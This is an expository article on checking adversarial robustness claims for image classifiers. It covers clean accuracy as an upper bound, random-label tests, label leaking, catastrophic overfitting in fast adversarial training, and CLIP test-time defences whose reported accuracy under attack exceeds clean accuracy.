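# Clean accuracy and random-label accuracy as checks on adversarial robustness claims for image classifiers

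## Clean, robust and random-label accuracy, and the limits they set

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Almost all modern classifiers are neural networks, and a very small change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make them return a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, and they usually support each one with a single number, the share of test pictures that the defended classifier still labels correctly under attack.

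Robust accuracy is easy to get wrong. The attack may have been too weak, the code may have had a bug, or the attack may have revealed the correct label to the classifier. Two checks that take little effort expose some of these errors. The first compares accuracy under attack with accuracy on unaltered images. The second replaces the true labels with random ones and measures the remaining accuracy.

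### Attacks, defences and failed attacks

Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, write an adversarial image as $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original and $\delta$ the perturbation. If $\delta$ were unlimited, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so evaluators cap its size with a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. Under the most common measure, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images, the usual budget is 8/255 of the brightness range. The $\ell_2$ norm instead caps the Euclidean length of $\delta$, so a large change to a few pixels can use as much of the budget as a small change to many.

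Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true label, and its gradient shows, for each colour value, whether brightening or darkening would raise it. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step and moves every colour value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

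PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of size $\eta$ and after each one moves the image back inside the budget (the projection $P$):

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y))\big).$$

A careless evaluator can choose PGD's settings badly, especially the step size. Croce and Hein (2020) therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

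Adversarial training, which trains the network on new adversarial examples generated as training proceeds, has the best record of any defence. Many other defences have only appeared to work because of gradient masking, which hides or distorts the gradients that attacks follow without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and Hein show that multiplying all the class scores by a large constant can cause this. The scaling makes the classifier almost certain of its answer without changing any decision, and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant. Their self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy loss left that model at 79.67% accuracy, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

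A failed attack can mean that no adversarial example exists within the budget, or only that the attack did not find one. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, illustrates this with a toy cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, which anyone can break by shifting back. Switching to 14 places defeats that attack but adds no security. A meaningful test therefore needs an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, but even that can fail for reasons other than the defence's robustness. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, built six automatic indicators of a malfunctioning attack, and they caution that a stronger attack may still exist when none of the six is triggered.

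Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

### Clean accuracy as a ceiling

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and a set $\Delta$ of allowed perturbations,

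$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad A_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

True robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The budget limits only how large a change the attacker can make, so the attacker may leave the image unchanged ($\delta = 0$). The minimum over all allowed changes is therefore at most the value at $\delta = 0$, which is $\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$. This holds for every image, so it also holds for the average.

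*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into natural error, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, and the gap between them is the boundary error. This gap is wide in practice. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have clean accuracies between 82% and 94%, and between 27% and 64% under AutoAttack.

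Nobody can check every allowed perturbation of an image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. Papers therefore report an estimate, the share of images on which a particular attack failed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes this estimate as an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may turn up later. Clean accuracy is also an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and either bound can be the higher of the two. Reported robust accuracy can therefore exceed clean accuracy, even though true robust accuracy cannot.

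When reported robust accuracy is higher than clean accuracy, the cause is usually a scoring error. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 unaltered images right. The evaluator attacks all 100 and scores only the altered image that the attack returns for each. The attack is weak, so it turns only five of the 80 wrong, and it happens to push eight of the other 20 into the correct class. The paper reports 83% robust accuracy. But an attacker is free to leave an image unaltered, so all 20 images that the classifier already got wrong should count as errors, which makes the correct figure for this run 75%.

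Pintor and colleagues found a bug of this kind, which they call "silent success", in the PGD code of the four most-used attack libraries of the time. The code returned the last image on the attack's path, even if it was not adversarial, and discarded adversarial examples found earlier.

A working attack would seldom correct a classifier's mistakes, since every step pushes away from the true label. When accuracy rises under attack, something has made the steps helpful on balance. The cause may be useless gradients, randomness in the defence, or label leakage, in which the defended classifier recovers the true label from traces that the attack leaves in the image. Problems with the comparison itself should be ruled out first. Some papers measure robust accuracy on a subset of the test set, which can be easier than the whole. The ceiling on robust accuracy is the clean accuracy of the defended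 model, not that of another network. A classifier with random components may also classify the same image differently each time, which changes the definition of robust accuracy and makes the comparison less clear.

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy if an evaluator counts an image as robust only when the classifier is right on the original and on every altered version that any attack produced. This is the correct way to score, but it means that the ceiling holds by construction and no longer tests anything. A figure below the ceiling is also only weak evidence of robustness. One defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had a clean accuracy of 98.86% and a reported robust accuracy of 64.25%, but AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy to 0.00%.

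### Reporting rules: the 2019 checklist and RobustBench

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, drew up the checklist that most later evaluations refer to. Clean accuracy is among the items that can invalidate a robustness claim if neglected, because users may not accept any loss of accuracy on ordinary images where attacks are rare and do little harm. For defences that can reject inputs, they ask for a curve showing how the rejection threshold affects clean accuracy.

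They also ask for sanity tests on the attack. A many-step attack should beat a one-step attack, and a larger budget should never lower the success rate. Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the original attack had not converged. With no limit on the budget, the attack should succeed on every image. The attack should also work on the model with the defence removed.

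One of the tests uses a second upper limit on robust accuracy. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey square. The classifier gives that square one label, which is correct for at most the fraction of images in the most common class. With ten equal classes, true robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is therefore at most 10% for any defence.

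Carlini and colleagues also want results reported per image. If one attack breaks 40% of the images and a second breaks a different 40%, the defence scores 60% against each attack but only 20% against an attacker who can use both. They warn that the items on their checklist are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defence could satisfy all of them, but people tend to skip this warning.

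RobustBench lists each model's standard (clean) accuracy next to its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at perturbation budgets set by the benchmark. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The top CIFAR-10 entry in the paper, from March 2021, has 92.23% standard accuracy and 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found, which is 66.56% for this model. The maintainers run the evaluation themselves and mark models trained on extra data, which improves both standard and robust accuracy.

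The benchmark excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, whose answers involve randomness, or that run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs mostly make standard attacks fail without adding much real robustness. The drawback is that a good defence of one of these kinds cannot be listed, though Croce and colleagues say they would lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test appeared.

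For the remaining models, AutoAttack raises a warning flag when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved, which is a sign of masked gradients. The rule came from the case of a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and rerunning Square Attack with 30 random starts lowered it to 7.40%. AutoAttack is still the benchmark's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

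### Random labels and the chance level

Clean accuracy is a routine part of any robustness report, but random labels are not. Neither the checklist nor the RobustBench rules call for them, and there seems to be no standard protocol. Researchers occasionally use random labels in the scoring, the attack or the training, and each use tests something different.

When random labels are used in scoring, the evaluator keeps the classifier's predictions fixed and shuffles the true labels. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) provides an example from outside robustness research, with a classifier that guesses from brain signals which of ten digits a person has in mind. The classifier was right on 22.6% of 1,000 test cases. The researchers then shuffled the 1,000 labels 100,000 times and recomputed the accuracy each time. The results centred on 10%, and an accuracy of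 12.3% was enough for significance at the 1% level, so 22.6% was far above what would be expected by chance.

The centre of that distribution follows from a short calculation. Let $p_k$ be the share of test images with label $k$ and $q_k$ the share of predictions that are $k$. After shuffling, an image for which the classifier predicted $k$ carries label $k$ with probability $p_k$. A fraction $q_k$ of the images have that prediction, so the expected accuracy is

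$$A_{\text{chance}} = \sum_k p_k\, q_k.$$

With $K$ equally common classes, every $p_k$ is $1/K$ and the $q_k$ sum to 1, so the expected accuracy is $1/K$ however often the classifier predicts each class. With unequal classes it can be much higher. If 90% of images belong to one of two classes and the classifier predicts that class 80% of the time, independently of the true label, the expected accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$.

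Statisticians know the sum as the chance-agreement term in Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. A clean accuracy of 85% on ten equally sized classes gives $\kappa = 0.75/0.90 \approx 0.83$.

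CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images in ten equal classes. If the evaluator draws a fresh random label for each image, every prediction matches with probability 0.1, so random-label accuracy is about 10%, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 10{,}000} = 0.003$, or 0.3 percentage points. A result of 12% would mean a bug in the scoring code. Since the expected result is known in advance, this form of the test can find little besides bugs. It cannot measure robustness, because the predictions of a network that gets every attacked image wrong will still match about 10% of the random labels.

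Random-label accuracy tests whether a defended classifier gets the label from the attack's perturbation. An attack needs a label to compute its loss, and the evaluator can supply a random label instead of the true one. The attack then perturbs the image to make the classifier less likely to output that label. If the classifier still outputs it more often than chance, the information must come from the perturbation, because the original image contains none about the random label. The test works only with attacks that try to make their label less likely, because an attack that tries to make a chosen label more likely is supposed to produce that label.

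Randomising the training labels requires training a new classifier, so the test evaluates the whole training procedure rather than one model. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that permuting labels for one fixed classifier tests whether that classifier differs from chance, while retraining on permuted labels tests whether any classifier learned this way would. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) uses the retraining version to attach a p-value to a model's performance. Within robustness research, *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) randomly reassigns both the training and test labels of MNIST and measures clean and adversarial accuracy. Large networks can memorise random training labels, so accuracy is expected to be at chance only on images held out of training. A related test, applied in *Evaluating the Robustness of the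 "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), retrains only the last layer so that every image has an adversarial example planted nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it.

A classifier that answers "cat" for every image shows why the chance level matters. With ten equal classes, it scores 10% on clean images, 10% under attack, because no perturbation changes its answer, and 10% on random labels. Its ratio of robust to clean accuracy is that of a perfect defence, even though it has learned nothing.

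Zhang and colleagues give a two-class example in which a classifier that always answers "positive" achieves the lowest possible robust error. They divide a line into segments of length $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels, so that every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a point with the other label. The best classifier for clean data makes no errors on that data, but its robust error is 100%. The constant classifier is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. A small drop in accuracy under attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless clean accuracy is known to be well above chance.

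Robust accuracy can fall below chance when a model's defences are completely broken. The formula for $A_{\text{chance}}$ assumes predictions that are unrelated to the labels, whereas an attacker knows the true label and steers the prediction away from it. Salvatore and colleagues use an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), an undefended model got none of 10,000 test images right under 20-step PGD. With ten equal classes, zero accuracy gives a kappa of about −0.11, the lowest possible value.

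Some defended models also fall below the 10% accuracy that a classifier would get on CIFAR-10 by always answering "cat". Three of the CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein tested had reported robust accuracies of 32.32%, 31.4% and 15.5%, but AutoAttack reduced them to 0.28%, 0.00% and 0.26%.

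## ImageNet models that scored higher under attack than on clean images

By 2016 researchers had tried adversarial training only on small data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016) applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using Inception v3, a standard network of the time. They trained mainly on one-step attacks because many-step attacks took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. Each training batch held 16 clean images and 16 attacked ones, with an attack budget drawn at random up to 16/255.

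"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" describes a network trained and tested on FGSM images. Its accuracy on the 50,000 validation images was much higher under attack than on the clean images. A second network was trained and tested with a one-step attack that, unlike FGSM, does not use the true label. Its accuracy fell by a few percentage points under attack, as one would expect.

| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
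|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, computed from the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At 8/255 the first network gained 12.1 percentage points, or about 6,050 images. It had misclassified 23.4% of the clean images, so the attack must have corrected at least half of its mistakes. Elsewhere in the paper, Kurakin and colleagues measure robustness by the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. That ratio is 1.16 here, although they note that a successful attack should never push it above 1.

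### How the label gets into the image

FGSM raises some colour values and lowers others, in a pattern that depends on the picture, the network's weights and the label. If the evaluator gave FGSM the label "truck" for a picture of a cat, the pattern would be different. The altered image therefore contains information about the label that the original did not.

In training, the network receives these patterns together with the correct labels. It can reduce its loss on attacked images by becoming insensitive to the patterns, which is the defence's purpose, or by learning which patterns go with which labels. The second solution is easy to find because FGSM makes a simple, predictable change. The pattern also comes from the network's own gradient, so training can make it easier to recognise. At test time, the evaluator again computes FGSM from the true label, and the network recovers that label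 even for images it misclassifies when clean.

This gives no protection against a real attacker, who can use a different attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappeared with many-step attacks, presumably because these attacks produce patterns that are more varied and harder to predict.

A label counts as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image built using the true label but misclassifies a corresponding image built without it. By this definition, labels also leaked in an adversarially trained MNIST classifier from 2014. The leak was largest when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, where it affected 79 of the 10,000 test images. It had gone unnoticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy. Comparing the two accuracies reveals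 a leak only when the leak prevents more errors than the attack causes.

The count can also be too high. On some images, the attack that does not use the true label may be stronger than FGSM. The network then misclassifies the image under that attack but classifies it correctly under FGSM, even though it has not recovered any label.

### Replacing the label used by the attack

The obvious control is to take the true label out of the attack. The evaluator can give FGSM the label that the network predicts for the clean image, so that the step moves away from the network's current answer. Or the evaluator can choose a wrong class as a target and step towards it:

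$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y_{\text{target}})\big).$$

The target can be a random class or the class the network gives the lowest probability. In all these cases, the evaluator scores the answer against the true label. In the random-label test, the attack instead steps away from a random label, and the evaluator scores the answer against that same label.

A made-up example shows how the choices differ. Two networks each classify 800 of 1,000 clean test images correctly, and the images are split equally among ten classes. The trace-reading network always outputs the label used to compute a one-step attack, and it has no resistance to many-step attacks. The robust network changes its answer on 30% of images when FGSM pushes it away from that answer. When the original answer was wrong, a third of the changes give the correct class.

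| Attack (illustration) | Scored against | Trace-reading network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | true label | 80% | 80% |
| FGSM from the true label | true label | 100% | 56% |
| FGSM from the predicted label | true label | 80% | 58% |
| FGSM from a random label | random label | 100% | 7% |
| Many steps from the true label | true label | 0% | 50% |

FGSM from the true label shows that something is wrong with the trace-reading network, because its accuracy under attack is 100%, higher than its clean accuracy. FGSM from the predicted label gives both networks believable accuracies, so it doesn't reveal that the trace-reading network, which gets the higher one, has no robustness. Among the one-step attacks, the random-label test separates the two networks most clearly. The robust network's clean prediction matches the random label on about 100 images, and the attack changes 30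 of those predictions, leaving a random-label accuracy of 7%.

The two networks in the ImageNet table were trained differently, so the table does not isolate the effect of using the true label in testing. Another comparison in the same paper comes closer. Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM from the true label to test a network trained on single steps towards the least likely class. It scored 76.2% at 8/255, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 76.3%. The similar network in the table above, tested without the true label, scored about four points below its clean accuracy. Using the true label in the test may therefore raise the score somewhat, even for a network that never trained on FGSM.

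Passing this control is weak evidence of robustness. Kurakin and colleagues ran many-step attacks on a network trained with the least-likely-class method, which had 77.4% clean accuracy. In one-step tests, networks trained this way kept about 95% of their clean accuracy. With many small steps towards the least likely class, accuracy fell to 29.1% at 2/255, 3.0% at 8/255 and 1.5% at 16/255. The undefended network scored 23.3%, 1.8% and 0.7%, so the defence helped very little. Against a many-step version of FGSM at 8/255, the defended network scored slightly lower than the undefended one, 23.5% against 26.4%.

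Those figures do not cover the network that leaked labels, but *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) reports a CIFAR-10 experiment on label leaking. In that experiment, an FGSM-trained network had 55.2% accuracy on clean images, 99.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under a seven-step attack.

### What goes wrong with the predicted label

Kurakin and colleagues advise evaluators to replace the true label with the network's most likely label. This removes only part of the leak, because it changes the attack only on images that the network misclassifies. When the network classifies a clean image correctly, the predicted label is the true label, so FGSM produces the same altered image as before.

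At 8/255, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of FGSM images, so it was right on both versions of at least $76.6 + 88.7 - 100 = 65.3\%$ of the images. The predicted label matches the true label on these images, so FGSM from the predicted label would produce the same attacked images, and the network would still score at least 65.3%. If the score were below 76.6%, comparing it with clean accuracy would not reveal the remaining leak.

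Attacking with the predicted label can also inflate the robust accuracy of a network that has no label leaking. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) found this error in the published evaluation of EMPIR, a defence by Sen and colleagues that combines networks of different numerical precision. The attack code worked, but the evaluation gave it the predicted label instead of the true one. On some misclassified images, the attack changed the wrong prediction to the right one, and the evaluation counted these images as robust. When Zimmermann and colleagues switched to the true label, robust accuracy dropped drastically. Their test for weak attacks, which plants adversarial examples near each image, had missed the error because the classifier it builds is always right on clean images, so its predicted and true labels are the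 same.

Targeted attacks avoid both problems but can be weak, because it is hard to turn a picture into something very different within a small perturbation budget. Wang and Zhang attacked one CIFAR-10 network with three one-step attacks. Accuracy was 55.8% after a step away from the true label (FGSM), 55.4% after a step towards the most probable wrong class, and 75.5% after a step towards the least likely class. An evaluator who used only the last attack would have overstated robustness by about 20 points. A random target sometimes equals the true label, in which case the attack helps the network, so the evaluator should exclude the true label from the draw.

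So the true label is the right choice for an ordinary network, and it misleads when the network can recover the label from the perturbation. The predicted label misleads in that case as well, and it also misleads whenever the evaluator gives credit for corrected mistakes. The remedy is to use several attacks with the strict scoring rule described earlier, which requires a right answer on the clean image and under every attack. For a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$,

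$$\hat{A}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]\cdot \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i].$$

The first factor removes all credit for corrected mistakes, whether the corrections come from a leak or from the predicted label. In the illustration, it lowers the robust network's score from 58% to 56%, the same as with the true label. It does not expose the trace-reading network, which still scores 80% if FGSM is the only attack. Taking the minimum over the attacks does expose it if the set includes a many-step attack, which lowers the score to 0%. Adding an attack cannot raise the score, so FGSM can stay in the set as long as it is not the only attack.

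### From label leaking to catastrophic overfitting

More recent papers mostly discuss catastrophic overfitting, a sudden failure during adversarial training. *SORA* (2026) describes it as a collapse, mostly with one-step attacks, in which accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a few passes through the data while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. The scores resemble those seen in label leaking, but researchers have disagreed about whether the cause is the same.

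Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, doubted early on that the true label was essential to this effect, because they saw accuracy above the clean level even when they generated the adversarial images without true labels. They explained the effect by a reversal of the gradient along the path of the attack. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient at the attacked image was slightly negatively correlated with the gradient at the clean image for budgets of roughly 1/255 to 3/255. A larger step in the original direction then lowers the loss. Wang and Zhang's results also show that using a different label in training is not enough to prevent the effect. Their network trained on steps towards the least likely class had 92.6% accuracy on clean images, 97.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under a seven-step attack.

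*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the random-label test, which shows whether a network takes the label from the perturbation. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM until the collapse, and the test also used FGSM. A normal network should score below 10%. After the collapse, the score rose to over 90% for the network trained at 16/255 and to about 40% for the one trained at 8/255, so both were taking the label from the perturbation.

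He and colleagues also gradually increased the step size for one image and tracked the probability of the label used by the attack. That probability fell at first, as expected, then rose again as the step approached the full budget. Na and colleagues described the same kind of reversal, but here it occurred even for labels that did not fit the picture. A small part of the network caused it. In the collapsed network trained at 8/255, disabling one of the 64 channels in the first layer cut accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points.

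In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the perturbation that encodes the label. They averaged the FGSM patterns for each class during training and added a term to the training loss that penalises patterns close to the class average. The collapse did not occur with this term, which supports the idea that the network relies on a pattern shared by all images of a class. They compare this pattern to a backdoor trigger, a small mark that an attacker plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a label.

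Their results also show that a collapsed network can easily pass the comparison with clean accuracy. The first two rows of the table are from tests at 8/255, and the last three are from their tests at 16/255.

| Collapsed network | Clean | FGSM | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| He and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 75.9% | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 39.40% | 47.41% | 0.00% |
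| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 50.30% | 50.00% | 0.00% |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% |

The last two networks score below their clean accuracy under FGSM and have no robustness at all.

A more recent explanation relies less on the label. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, but about 70% of the robustness disappeared, so the loss gave training almost no signal to reverse the change. Pan describes the end state as gradient masking,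 in which the FGSM step does nothing and the network in effect trains on clean images. An attack that did nothing would give about 10% on the random-label test. He and colleagues measured 40% at the same budget, which is evidence that the attack still had an effect on their networks, although they had switched off weight decay, a standard regulariser, to make the collapse reproducible.

Nobody has found a remedy that works in every setting. Wang and Zhang prevented the label leak by starting FGSM from a randomly perturbed image, which raised accuracy under a seven-step attack from 0.0% to 46.4%. Random starts are not enough at a perturbation size of 16/255, where all three of Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. *LIET*, a 2025 method, addresses the concern raised in 2016 by removing label information during training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared it with about twenty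 other methods under identical conditions. On CIFAR-10, LIET reached 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,605 seconds of training, while the best multi-step method reached 50.49% after 7,027 seconds.

One-step training can therefore come close to many-step training, but some one-step methods remain unreliable. One of them, ELLE, averaged 47.19% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. This large spread suggests that one run had collapsed and that even 50-step PGD had largely failed to reveal it.

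Pan's own fix resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, compared with none of the four that used it, which averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts along with the weights. In one collapsed run, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images even though the model had lost its robustness on the test set, so the reset would not have triggered.

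## Test-time defences for CLIP that exceeded the model's clean accuracy

The ImageNet networks that scored higher under attack than on clean images in 2016 had learned during training to recover labels from perturbations. A decade later, accuracy under attack again exceeded clean accuracy, this time with defences that involve no training. These defences protect CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images to phrases. One of its two networks turns an image into a feature, which is a vector scaled to length 1, and the other does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". To classify an image, CLIP compares its feature with that of each class name and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The user can supply any list of classes, so the same model works on pets, cars or satellite images without further training.

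CLIP has almost no resistance to attack. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, tested it on 12 datasets totalling 142,606 test images and found an average clean accuracy of 66.52%. PGD with ten steps cut this to 3.40% at a budget of 1/255 and to 0.07% at 4/255. Three adversarially trained versions of CLIP kept between 23% and 31% at 1/255, but their clean accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than the original model's.

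Test-time defences change how CLIP processes each incoming image, attacked or not, without changing the model's weights. TTC, an early example from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), runs PGD on the image to counteract a possible attack. AOM and DefendCLIP correct the image's feature instead.

### Moving past the average of noisy copies

Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, built AOM (anchor-guided one-step linear movement) on the observation that random noise helps CLIP against adversarial attacks. An adversarial perturbation has to fit the image closely, and noise disturbs that fit, so the features of noisy copies of the attacked image tend to lie closer to the clean feature than the attacked feature does.

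AOM makes $M$ copies of the image $x$, adds Gaussian noise $\eta_i$ of scale $\sigma$ to each, and averages their features $v$. It then moves the original feature towards this average $a(x)$:

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} v(x + \sigma\eta_i), \qquad \tilde{v}(x) = v(x) + \alpha\,[a(x) - v(x)].$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the feature unchanged, and setting $\alpha = 1$ replaces it with the average. AOM and DefendCLIP use $\alpha = 1.2$, which moves the feature past the average by a fifth of the original distance between the two points.

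AOM corrects every image, including clean ones, and lowered average clean accuracy to 50.60% in Malik and colleagues' tests. DefendCLIP, which Brahma and Biswas (2026) introduced in *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, corrects only images that look attacked. It adds weak noise and then stronger noise to an image, and measures how far the image's feature moves each time. An attacked image's feature often barely moves under weak noise but moves far under strong noise, so DefendCLIP applies the correction when the second distance exceeds the first by more than 35%. This check kept clean accuracy at 62.70%, though in Brahma and Biswas's measurements it raised the time per image from 0.040 to 0.102 seconds.

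### Credit for images that CLIP had wrong

According to Malik and colleagues, the developers of both defences attacked every test image, including those that CLIP already misclassified, and counted every right answer after the correction. Let $f$ be undefended CLIP, $d$ the defended classifier and $x_i'$ the attacked image. The reported accuracy then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]\,\mathbf{1}[d(x_i') = y_i]}_{\text{CLIP was right before the attack}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i]\,\mathbf{1}[d(x_i') = y_i]}_{\text{CLIP was wrong before the attack}}$$

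Malik and colleagues call the first part true robustness and the second label leakage.

The second part ought to be tiny. PGD steps away from the true label, so it drives a misclassified image even further from the right class, and a correction that exactly undid the attack would bring back the wrong answer. The trouble is that the correction can overshoot. Let $m(v)$ be the true class's lead over a rival class, meaning the difference between their two cosine similarities with the image feature $v$. The lead is linear in the feature, so the correction acts on it in the same way:

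$$m(\tilde{v}) = m(v) + \alpha\,[m(a) - m(v)].$$

Rescaling the corrected feature to length 1 doesn't change the sign of the lead. Suppose CLIP misclassifies a truck as a car, so the truck class has a negative lead. The numbers below are invented.

| Image of a truck (illustration) | Lead before correction | Lead at the noisy average | After correction, α = 1.2 | After correction, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
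| Not attacked | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.12 | −1.2 |
| Attacked | −5.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | +2.0 |
| Attacked with a larger budget | −9.0 | −2.5 | −1.2 | +4.0 |

The attack lowers the truck's lead from −1 to −5, and the noise undoes most of that, so the direction from the attacked feature to the noisy average points towards "truck". PGD used the true label to choose the direction of the attack, and the correction moves the feature back the opposite way. With $\alpha = 2$, the feature moves past its starting point and into the correct class. Without an attack, the noise moves the feature only slightly and in no useful direction, so the answer stays wrong. A larger attack makes the correction larger, which helps if $\alpha$ is large enough.

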